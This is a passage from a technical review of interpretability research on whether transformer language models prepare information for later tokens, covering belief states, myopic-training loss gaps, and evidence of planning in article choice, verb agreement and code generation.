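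If the next token depends on the state of the source generating the text, a model has to estimate that state just to predict the next token well. The same estimate carries information about later tokens, so a probe can use it to predict them. This is the breadcrumbs account, and it requires no off-diagonal terms (gradients from the loss at later positions to the computation at earlier ones).

In other cases, two beliefs give the same next-token probabilities but differ about what comes later. One of the examples from Shai and colleagues is a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts reading at an unknown point and sees only two digits:

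| Digits so far | What is due next | Next digit (k = 1) | Digit after that (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 | The random digit | 0 or 1, 50% each | Always 0 |
| 1 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, 50% each | 1 in 75% of cases |

The difference between "0 1" and "1 0" doesn't help predict the next digit, but it does help predict the one after that. A recurrent network that merged the two cases would lose the information required for that later prediction, because its state is its only record of the past. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that, to predict the next token as well as possible, a recurrent network must keep everything relevant to the entire future. For transformers, they make the weaker hypothesis that the belief is present somewhere across the layers at each position.

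Shai and colleagues tested it on two small sources. The first, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. A linear map recovered the beliefs from the vector after the last layer. The beliefs form a fractal pattern, which became clearer during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. But in Mess3, different beliefs also give different next-token probabilities, so direct learning could account for the result.

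The second source emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where a group of three begins, the first bit alone doesn't help predict either the second or the third, each of which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But once the second bit is known, the first determines the third. A probe for k = 2 that doesn't receive the intervening token would therefore do no better than chance, even if the hidden state stored the first bit perfectly. By the conditional measure from the earlier section, that hidden state would provide a full bit of extra information.

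This source has 36 distinct beliefs, many with the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the model had kept distinctions that predicting the next token didn't require. But the researchers could recover the beliefs only by combining the vectors from all layers at a position, so the experiment doesn't show that one hidden state, in the sense used here, holds the whole belief in linear form.

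Decoding a belief from a model isn't enough to show that the model learned to compute it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on other sources, each with four states, and linear probes recovered the beliefs well, with R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But the probes did about as well on transformers with random weights, and a probe that received only the last four tokens did as well or better. Beliefs can therefore be easy to decode simply because the recent tokens are. This can't explain why the Mess3 pattern became clearer during training.

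### When a transformer can do without a belief state

The argument for recurrent networks fails for transformers because attention can go back to the original tokens. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with a language of two sequences, ACA and BCB. After "A" or "B", the next token is always "C", so the final vector, which goes to the output, can be identical in both cases. Once "C" has appeared, the model attends to the first token and copies it. Its next-token predictions are perfect, yet its final vector at the first position contains nothing about the third token. The proof concerns only that final vector. The embedding at the same position still identifies "A" or "B", so a probe on an early layer could predict the third token even if the model had computed nothing in advance for that prediction.

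Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude that ordinary training does not push a transformer to compress the past into one vector. They add an objective that does, training the model to predict the final vector at the next position from the current final vector and the next token. They prove that a model that meets both objectives perfectly has a belief state at every position.

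Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found this difference between the architectures in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. They trained transformers and GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs, on a source where part of the belief had no effect on the next token. They then trained both further on a task whose later answers depended on that part, using strong weight decay, which shrinks weights unless the loss keeps them in place. A linear probe's score for reading that part of the belief stayed at 99% to 102% of its original value in the GRU but fell to 64% in the transformer. The long training runs used only one random seed, but the result is what one would expect if a recurrent network has to carry the information and a transformer can partly recompute it.

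Early computation can help a transformer even though it can look back at earlier tokens. In the sine task, all the raw inputs were available when the model needed the sum, but two layers weren't enough to process them at that point. Preparing in advance therefore helps when the later computation would otherwise need more layers or capacity than the transformer has, but not when a single lookup is enough, as in ACA and BCB. Even when preparation would help, training may not produce it, which is why ordinary next-token training fails on some path-finding puzzles.

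The sources that Shai and colleagues used had three to five states. For real text, a full belief about everything that could affect the rest of the document would need far more dimensions than a hidden state has, so a language model can keep at most a compressed version. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can be unreliable even at tracking simple states that need only a finite memory. The theory of optimal prediction therefore identifies information that would be useful to a language model, but it can't establish that a particular model stores it.

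## Do trained language models prepare for later tokens, or is the information a by-product?

Both seem to happen, but small models trained on ordinary text get most of the benefit of context without preparing for later tokens. Most of the evidence comes from myopic training, in which the loss on a later token can't change what the model computes at earlier positions.

### GPT-2 without preparation

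Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. They compared four kinds of training:

| Training | What a position can use from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Vectors shaped by their own next token and by later ones | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Vectors shaped only by their own next token | 3.40 |
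| Locally myopic | Vectors from the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No context | Nothing | 5.33 |

Context lowers the ordinary model's loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05 and the myopic model's by 5.33 − 3.40 = 1.93, so the myopic model keeps 1.93/2.05, or about 94%, of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

Not all of the 94% comes from features that earlier positions computed. Attention in the first layer can read the earlier words directly from their embeddings, and knowing just the last few words already improves a prediction a great deal. A model that could attend only to embeddings would be a more informative baseline than one with no context.

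The remaining myopia gap of 0.12 is not negligible either. It means that the ordinary model gives the correct token about 13% more probability, on (geometric) average, than the myopic model does. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, increasing the size of standard transformers from 379 to 831 million parameters lowered their loss by 0.11. That was on different text, so the comparison is only rough, but language model developers pay a lot for improvements of this size.

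The locally myopic model's advantage of 0.02 is an estimate of how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model loses by helping later predictions. The reduction is therefore probably not large, though it may be higher than 0.02, since better training might have produced a larger advantage.

Wu and colleagues take the 0.02 as further support for breadcrumbs. But it would also be small if the model pre-cached a lot without making its next-token predictions much worse. Transformers in the sine task stored values they mostly never used, probably because they had plenty of room. So the gap of 0.12 is the better guide to how much preparation helps later predictions, and the 0.02 is the better guide to how much it harms the prediction of the next token.

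Wu and colleagues also compared the two models' losses at each position on a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books. The overall loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. The myopic model did better at the start of the window, since there was almost no earlier text in which to prepare anything and it could devote its whole capacity to the next token. It quickly fell behind as the preceding text grew longer, as one would expect if the ordinary model pre-caches. If myopic training were merely a harder way to train a network, the myopic model would probably do worse at the start too.

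### Does the gap grow with model size?

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile. The gap between ordinary and myopic training increased with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

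A plausible reason for such a trend is that larger models usually have more layers. They can therefore learn more computations of the kind that Conditioned Majority requires, in which one position prepares an intermediate result and a later position processes it further.

However, the Pythia experiment is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 one. The 10 million sequences were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started from a public checkpoint from ordinary training. The myopic runs began with whatever pre-caching the model had already learned. The measured gap may be too small if some of that pre-caching survived, or too large if myopic training damaged existing circuits faster than the model could learn replacements.

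The training settings also changed with model size. The smallest model trained on 512 sequences at a time and the largest on 64, so the smallest received about 20,000 updates and the largest about 156,000, although the largest's learning rate was five times lower. At each size, the ordinary and myopic runs used the same settings, so these differences can't create a gap by themselves. But they may affect how thoroughly myopic training undid the earlier pre-caching, and so how steeply the gap appears to grow. The short sequences probably had the opposite effect, because no position could benefit from anything prepared more than 63 tokens earlier.

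### Separating storage from prediction

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, a more recent paper, looks for the same conflict without myopic training. If the same features help with current and later predictions, a model should gain nothing from computing features for each separately. The paper tests this by adding a placeholder after every token. The model predicts the next token at the placeholder, and the token's own position mainly stores information for later. Later positions can attend to all earlier tokens but only to the 64 most recent placeholders.

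This design lowered the loss at all five sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.678 billion. That looks like a conflict that grows with scale, but the placeholders also nearly double the computation. A control model has the same placeholders and the same amount of computation, but uses the placeholder both to predict and to store. Here are the reductions in loss compared with a standard transformer:

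| Parameters | Control, roles combined | Roles separated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.021 |
| 831 million | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 1.678 billion | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.020 |

The benefit of separation is about 0.02 and doesn't grow with size. The growth in the total benefit comes from the extra computation, which also helps the control. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but three runs of the 131-million-parameter model on half the data gave a similar difference of 0.015. On text from other sources the difference was larger, between 0.05 and 0.10. These results are evidence against a pure breadcrumbs account, though on the training distribution the effect of the conflict is about as small as the 0.02 from GPT-2 would suggest.

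The same paper also measures how strongly later losses affect an earlier position during training. For each position i and distance k, it computes

r(k) = ‖∇ᵢℓᵢ₊ₖ‖ / ‖∇ᵢℓᵢ‖

The ratio divides the size of the gradient that reaches position i from the loss k positions later by the size of the gradient from the position's own loss. At every distance up to 512, this ratio was higher at the storage positions of the separated model than in a standard transformer, and lower at the placeholders. So the design routes the two training signals to different places. But the size of a gradient only measures how strongly training pushes on a computation, so it doesn't show how much the model ends up storing as a result.

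Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave storage and prediction separate weights in models with up to 327 million non-embedding parameters. Linear probes on the last storage layer predicted the next token with a loss of 4.8 to 5.4, similar to a bigram table's 5.24. Probes on the last prediction layer reached 3.5 to 3.7. Yet the predictions depended heavily on the stored vectors. When Kim let the prediction layers read only the nearest 64 stored vectors, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.40.

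A vector can therefore predict the next token poorly and still be very useful to the model. This doesn't prove pre-caching, because the prediction at the same position also uses the stored vector, so the loss at that position helps to shape it. The architecture also encourages a division of labour that a standard transformer may not have. In the ordinary 12-layer transformer that Kim trained for comparison, the identity of the previous token stayed easy to decode up to layer 10, then faded sharply in the last two layers. A standard model may therefore handle the two roles partly at different depths, which would help to explain why combining them does so little harm.

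### Children's stories and simple syntax

A second myopia experiment gave a much larger gap. Rofin and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers, with 128-dimensional hidden states, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each training example was a 64-token excerpt from a random place in a story. Over ten random seeds, the ordinary models had an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. The gap of 0.76 means that the myopic models gave the correct token, on geometric average, less than half the probability that the ordinary models gave it. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, although they measured loss and not the coherence of generated stories.

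To find out what pre-caching was for, Rofin and colleagues trained probes to read 21 features from the hidden states: the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical relations (such as subject or object), and how far into the original story the token was. The probes did about equally well on myopic and ordinary models. They then retraced the ordinary models' training and split the gradient into its parts, as they did for Othello. For parts of speech and grammatical relations, direct learning from the next token contributed far more than pre-caching in every layer.

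So simple syntax doesn't require pre-caching, even in a setting where removing pre-caching greatly raises the loss. This is unsurprising, because a word's part of speech follows largely from the word itself and its neighbours, and it helps to predict what comes next. The result is weaker evidence about long-distance grammar, such as agreement between a subject and a verb many words later.

For the position in the story, however, pre-caching contributed more than direct learning did in the middle two of the four layers. The model sees only a short excerpt, so it has to infer from the content whether a story is just beginning or about to end. Pre-caching's contribution to this feature appeared fairly suddenly during training, and Rofin and colleagues take this as a hint that the model had developed a circuit involving the feature. But a single feature can't account for a gap of 0.76, and it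 is still unknown what else the ordinary models prepared.

### Which features affect later predictions?

Retracing the training of a large model would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few recognisable features. For each feature, they found texts in which it was highly active, removed it at the position where it was strongest, and measured how the predictions changed there and over the following tokens. Let d₁ be the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the feature, and dₖ the same for the token at distance k. The ratio is

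Q(w) = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁

where w is the feature's direction. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.10 and each of the nine after it by 0.01, Q(w) is 0.9. A high value means that the feature matters mostly for later predictions. Under certain approximations, Q(w) equals the ratio of pre-caching to direct learning in the gradient around the finished model.

After discarding features with little effect on any prediction, Rofin and colleagues had 14,565 left. These are some of the most extreme ones:

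| What the feature responds to | Q(w) |
|---|---|
| References to scripts and stylesheets in web code | 0.002 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Articles and determiners before nouns | 0.013 |
| Colons and other punctuation | 757 |
| Software licensing terms | 1,854 |
| Code structure and control flow | 3,308 |
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |

The low value for articles makes sense because an article mostly affects the next word, while a class definition determines much of the code below it. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were overrepresented at both extremes, so the link between formal text and pre-caching is not simple. But when Rofin and colleagues added high-Q features to the hidden states, the model wrote more code and punctuation, and they saw no comparable effect for low-Q features.

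The largest values of Q(w) probably exaggerate how much these features matter later. If the next token is nearly certain, as it often is in code, removing a feature barely changes that prediction, and the ratio becomes very large even when the later effect is modest. Rofin and colleagues averaged the ratio over several texts, so one text with a tiny d₁ could dominate the average. Q(w) also doesn't show whether a feature arose through pre-caching or circuit sharing.

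Q(w) is also used in the earlier finding that linear lookahead maps align better with features that matter mainly for the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues call this negative correlation strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain lookahead.

Alignment is good evidence of what linear maps use on average. But the maps were trained on a general sample of the Pile, and the features with the highest Q(w) are mostly about code. A feature that is very informative in a few kinds of text may have little influence on a map fitted to all of them. Alignment also doesn't measure how much worse the map would do without the feature, so a stronger test would be to remove the high-Q features and measure how much the map's accuracy falls.

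### Why are the two myopia gaps so different?

Wu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.12, and Rofin and colleagues one of 0.76. The experiments differ in almost every respect except the length of the sequences:

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reading-comprehension data | Generated children's stories |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 768 | 128 |
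| Training | 4.6 million sequences, once | 256,000 sequences, about four times |
| Updates | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequence length | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the gap grew with size in the Pythia runs, so the smaller TinyStories models should have had the smaller gap. The text may matter more, since children's stories keep returning to the same few characters and objects, and a model may gain a lot from keeping track of them. The myopic models may also have learned more slowly and might have caught up somewhat after 1,000 updates. Without a no-context baseline for TinyStories, we can't calculate what share of the benefit of context the myopic models kept.

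Another possible reason is that the two groups blocked the gradient at different points. When a position attends to an earlier vector hⱼ, it reads it through two learned matrices. W_K turns hⱼ into a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and W_V turns it into a value, which is the content that the later position receives. If stop(·) marks the point where the gradient ends, Wu and colleagues compute

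kⱼ = W_K · stop(hⱼ), vⱼ = W_V · stop(hⱼ)

whereas Rofin and colleagues, by their description, compute

kⱼ = stop(W_K hⱼ), vⱼ = stop(W_V hⱼ)

Suppose the model is at "New" and gives "York" too little probability. In both versions, the error can't change the vector at "in". In Wu and colleagues' version, it can still change W_K and W_V, so the model learns to find and extract what that vector already contains. They count these matrices as part of the later position's computation. In Rofin and colleagues' version, the matrices learn only from each position's attention to itself. Training can still adjust how the model searches earlier tokens and what it does with the result, but it can't adjust those tokens' keys and values to suit later positions.

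The stricter version may therefore make it harder to use breadcrumbs as well as preventing pre-caching. If so, part of the 0.76 gap comes from reading earlier tokens less well, and the gap overstates the value of preparation. The myopic models could still use earlier tokens to some extent, since they scored 100% on the Majority task, which required counting them. But following a story requires much more selective reading than counting a few tokens.

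Neither paper tests this explanation, but training the TinyStories models with Wu and colleagues' implementation would. If the gap fell from 0.76 to about 0.12, the implementation would be the main cause, and if it hardly changed, the text or the training would be. Until then, the GPT-2 figure is the cleaner estimate of what pre-caching contributes, because the myopic GPT-2 model could learn how to use information from earlier tokens.

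### How can pre-caching matter if probes mostly read breadcrumbs?

Comparing the loss from myopic and ordinary training tests whether a model predicts better when earlier positions can prepare for later ones, at any distance and in any form. A lookahead probe tests whether the token at a fixed distance can be decoded from one hidden state, without the words in between. Information can therefore improve later predictions even if a lookahead probe can't decode a later token from it.

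Many transformers handle repeated phrases by recording at each token which token came before it. If a text mentions "Madison Square", the model records at "Square" that the previous token was "Madison". When "Madison" appears again two hundred words later, attention finds that record and copies "Square". In Kim's separated models, the storage layers kept these records and the prediction layers mostly did the matching. The record helps the model find "Square" later, but it is of little use to a probe at "Square" that predicts the token two positions ahead, because it identifies the previous token rather than upcoming ones.

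Even this record may arise without pre-caching. Knowing the previous word also helps to predict the next one, so a myopic model could learn to store it too. Overlaps like this are probably one reason the myopic GPT-2 kept so much of the benefit of context.

Linear lookahead maps have the opposite bias. They can predict later tokens from the predicted next token or the topic, both of which the model needs for its next prediction anyway. Pre-cached information often becomes useful only after more tokens or more layers, as with the first bit of the XOR source, so a linear map may not be able to use it. Whether a probe succeeds at k = 2 is therefore poor evidence of whether the model prepares for later tokens.

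*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this view. It compresses hidden states into discrete codes and measures how much information the codes for the preceding text contain about the states from which a model later produces its tokens. Codes from the last layer contained the most information, for both immediate and future tokens. The model uses the last layer's output only to predict the next token, so any information there about later tokens must be a by-product of that prediction or left over from earlier layers. However, the measure may favour the last layer because the states being predicted also come from that layer.

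### What averages hide

All the myopia gaps are averages over every token in a text, and most tokens need no preparation. If pre-caching made only one token in fifty about 7 times more probable, which lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats, removing it would raise the average loss by only 0.04 nats. A gap of 0.12 could therefore mean a slight disadvantage on every token or a serious one on a few, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues broke the gap down by type of token.

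Average loss can understate the effect on particular tokens. In an experiment by Kim on the ordinary 12-layer transformer, removing the three attention heads that most strongly recorded previous tokens raised the average loss by 0.096, but raised it by 0.300 on tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the text. The multiplication task is a more extreme example, since the myopic model nearly always failed on padded five-digit numbers.

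In general web text, the choice of one word rarely depends on a particular word further ahead. Two exceptions are choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word, and writing a line that must end in a rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* studied both. Some models had features for a coming word such as "accountant" that made them write "an" instead of "a", but even large models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

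## Does a word the model is going to write change the words it writes first?

Sometimes it does, but most of the good evidence concerns neighbouring words. The shortest test uses the English indefinite article, which psychologists also use to study prediction in human readers. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". The article is at k = 1 and the noun that determines it is at k = 2, so the model needs information about how the noun begins before writing it.

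### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word (k = 2 or beyond) causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that fit the later word. A feature for "accountant" meets both conditions if it makes the model write "accountant" and also the "an" before it.

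The earlier example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 shows that a later word can be decodable even when neither condition is met. The imagined "Austin" representation would meet only the first condition, because it doesn't cause the model to write "is".

### A neuron for "an"

In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that chooses between "a" and "an". They struggled to find a prompt that made the model write "an". The one that worked described picking a pear from a pear tree and ended "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model gave "a" a higher probability than "an".

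They then copied the activations of single neurons from the apple run into the lemon run. Copying one neuron in layer 31 recovered half the difference between the scores for "an" and "a". Its output weights point towards the vector for "an", so it raises the score of "an" when it is active. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, found that attention heads activate such neurons in particular contexts. For example, one head activated a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as".

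The apple prompt is a weak test of planning because it already contains the word "apple", which the model may only have had to retrieve from the prompt. GPT-2 Large is also bad at predicting "an" in general. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

### Features for a word that isn't in the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts that describe the noun without naming it, ran them on the open Qwen-3 models, and traced the computation with transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one MLP. It takes the MLP's input h and computes a long list of feature values, z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), most of which are zero. It then estimates the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Each layer's transcoder has 163,840 features, and researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes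 more probable. A feature circuit is a graph of how the active features affect each other and the output on one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, which makes these effects linear and lets them be calculated exactly. The circuit therefore omits any effect a feature has on the attention weights.

In Qwen-3 14B, the circuit for the accountant prompt contains features for accounting and for tokens that begin with "acc". These activate further features that promote "a" or "an", which raise the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen count a feature at the end of the prompt as a planning feature if it promotes the later word or its beginning, or if that word appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most.

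They tested three kinds of agreement:

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Success on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "an accountant" | 0.6B and 1.7B never choose "an"; recall rises with size and passes 80% at 14B |
| is / are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "is 1" | Models below 8B mostly fail to choose "is"; larger ones always succeed |
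| el / la (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "el pulpo" (the octopus) | Recall of "la" rises with size but never passes 60% |

Recall here is how often the model chooses a given form when the prompt requires it. Overall accuracy would be misleading because 353 of the 458 English noun prompts require "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time.

In the counting task, the smaller models could often compute the number but didn't use it to choose the verb before it. Even when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the correct number, writing sentences like "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were much less accurate after a wrong verb, and tended to write "1" after "is" whatever the correct answer was. So in these larger models, the verb already in the text also influences the number that follows.

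### Changing the planning features

To find out whether a model uses its planning features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero on prompts the model had got right, and multiplied them by five on prompts it had got wrong. Setting them to zero made the correct article less probable, and multiplying them made it much more probable, but both effects occurred almost only on prompts that require "an". As a baseline, they made the same changes to an equal number of randomly chosen active features. Setting those to zero occasionally did some harm, and multiplying them didn't help.

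The asymmetry suggests that "a" is the default and that the model needs information about the noun mainly to override it, so a correct "a" is little evidence of planning. The counting task gave a similar result, as effects appeared only where the answer was "is".

A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" just because its direction happens to resemble the output vector for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes with all the other features frozen, so the planning features could only affect the output directly. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, such as those that promote articles.

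These experiments measure the article, so they are evidence of backward planning only. The evidence of forward planning comes from a separate experiment, in which Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. So the features can cause the later word, but whether they also affect the article depends on context.

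The circuits also help explain the effect of model size. The 0.6B and 1.7B models rarely have planning features active on "an" prompts. The 4B and 8B models have many when they choose the correct article and far fewer when they don't, while the 14B model has many whether or not it chooses correctly. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have a mechanism for using the planned noun to choose the article, but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough.

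In Spanish, changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them. Some of the features Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. They suggest that Qwen-3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese. They also tested ten sentences in Chinese, where a measure word stands between a number and its noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". They replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another, and in the most successful model this produced the other sentence's measure word 52% of the time.

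### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

The model may have stored "an accountant" as a unit, much as it stores a two-token word. In that case "an" is the first piece of the phrase, and the model doesn't work back from the noun to choose it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is much less plausible.

This reply answers only part of the objection. "There is 1" is also a common sequence, and the interventions in the counting task worked only for "is", so they concern a single later token. The experiment with frozen features answers the objection better. If the model retrieved the phrase as a unit, one might expect the noun's features to promote "an" directly, but they act mostly through separate features for articles.

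A noun the model has never encountered would be a stronger test, because it can't be part of a stored phrase. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* uses this test on three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to three billion parameters. (Allomorphs are variants of the same word or ending, such as "a" and "an".)

The researchers first trained a linear classifier to tell from a token's input embedding whether the word starts with a vowel sound. They trained it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When they removed the classifier's direction, d, from the embeddings, a new classifier could not tell the two kinds of word apart. The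 embeddings therefore seem to encode this distinction along essentially one direction.

They then made 500 artificial tokens by sampling embeddings that resemble those of real nouns, and varied each one only along d. They asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." with the token as the noun, and started the translation with "I saw". At the consonant end of d, nearly all the tokens got "a", and at the vowel end most got "an". The models can't have memorised an article for these tokens, so they must have a general way of matching the article to the sound. The models didn't have to predict the noun, though, because the Chinese sentence contained it. When the researchers asked whether the same nouns began with a vowel sound, changes along d had no consistent effect on the answers. So a model can use the sound to choose an article without being able to report it reliably.

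### Does the model read its own forecast?

The same study used *Future Lens* to test nouns that the model had to anticipate in ordinary text. Linear maps from late layers ranked the upcoming noun in their top five predictions about 90% of the time. In Llama 3.3 70B, they did so 82% of the time, compared with 45% at randomly chosen positions.

To test whether this forecast affects the article, the researchers translated the sound direction back to the position where the model chooses it. Let W be the matrix of the linear map, restricted so that it only rotates or reflects vectors and its transpose reverses it. The direction to change is then

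s = Wᵀd / ‖Wᵀd‖

They replaced the hidden state's component along s with the average for the opposite article:

h̃ = h − (hᵀs)s + αs

where α is that average. At the best layers, this switched the model's preferred article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases in the three small models. In the 70B model it did so in 86%, at layer 78 of 80. The method also switched between "le" or "la" and "l'" in a French model (75%), and between "un" and "uno" in an Italian one (66%).

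The study concludes that the model forecasts the noun and uses its sound to choose the article. But the French and Italian figures come from changes made after the last layer, where the model only normalises the vector and converts it into scores. Those changes must therefore act directly on the article's score, since no later step could use the forecast. A change at layer 78 of 80 leaves few layers that could use it, and by that depth s may overlap with the direction that separates "a" from "an" in the output. The artificial tokens are better evidence that the noun's sound influences the article, because that change enters at the embedding and passes through every layer. Freezing the later components, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help to show whether the forecast also has an indirect effect.

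### Can smaller models do it?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of backward planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions whose answers were common nouns, such as "an eye" or "a heart". For each pair of nouns, they averaged the hidden states over the questions leading to each noun, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference at one position at or near the end of a question. The models then gave the other noun more often, and used the matching "a" or "an" more often too.

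This result is compatible with the failure of small Qwen-3 models to write "an", because a model can respond to an artificial push towards "eye" without activating "eye" strongly enough by itself. The 4B and 8B Qwen-3 models, which had the route but didn't use it reliably, fit this explanation. The steering evidence also has a weakness. Every question that leads to "eye" also leads to "an", so the averaged difference may contain information about the article as well as the noun. Steering could then change the article even if the model didn't derive it from the noun.

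A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys remain if 4 out of 7 are lost, and started the answer with "Now there". Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and the number "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have influenced the number other than through the verb. This prompt was one of the most responsive to steering, which rarely changed the number on the others.

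### Planning without pre-caching

Choosing the right article doesn't require pre-caching. Anticipating "accountant" lowers the model's loss on "an", so the loss on that one token can teach the model the feature, and a myopically trained model could in principle learn it too. The experiments therefore support the claim that models use information about later words, but not the claim that they learned to compute it because it helps later predictions.

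During training, the text supplies the correct article whatever the model predicted, so a wrong guess doesn't make the noun harder to predict. This may help explain why the ability to plan appears only in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning helps more when models are trained on their own output, as in some reinforcement learning, because they have to continue from their mistakes.

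### Planning and improvising in code

Code offers longer distances. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, studied Gemma-2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. They count a feature as planning if it meets two criteria:

- *Future-token encoding:* the later token is among those that the feature promotes most.
- *Precursor influence:* suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

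If the feature matters only just before the later token, they call it improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They excluded cases where the later token was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense. In one planning case, the task was to sort pairs by their second value. After "sorted(marks", the model writes a comma and then "key=lambda x: x[1]", where the "1" selects the second value. When they suppressed features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. They conclude that the model had written the comma because it was going to write the "1" eight tokens later.

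The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Once the bracket is closed, there is no place left for the "1", so it may disappear only because of the first change, just as "York" disappears along with "New" in the Madison Square Garden example. Suppressing the features while keeping the comma would show whether they affect the "1" itself. The labels are also uncertain, because some features that met both criteria promoted one token from the later text alongside others unrelated to the task.

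Planning in a 2B model doesn't contradict the results from Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen measured how reliably models chose the right form over hundreds of prompts, while Nainani and colleagues searched for individual cases among tasks the model already solved. Hanna and Ameisen also expect models to learn planning separately for each kind of task, depending on how common the task is and how much planning lowers the loss. A small model could therefore plan when writing some programs and still write "a accountant".

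The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, it had features for both the right continuation and a wrong one, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan. But there were few tasks, and the planning tasks may just have been harder.

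They also gave the instruction-tuned model a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work had found that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, planned ahead when given this line. Gemma-2 2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria, and the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model had reached the last word.

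## Does a model settle on a rhyme before it writes the line?

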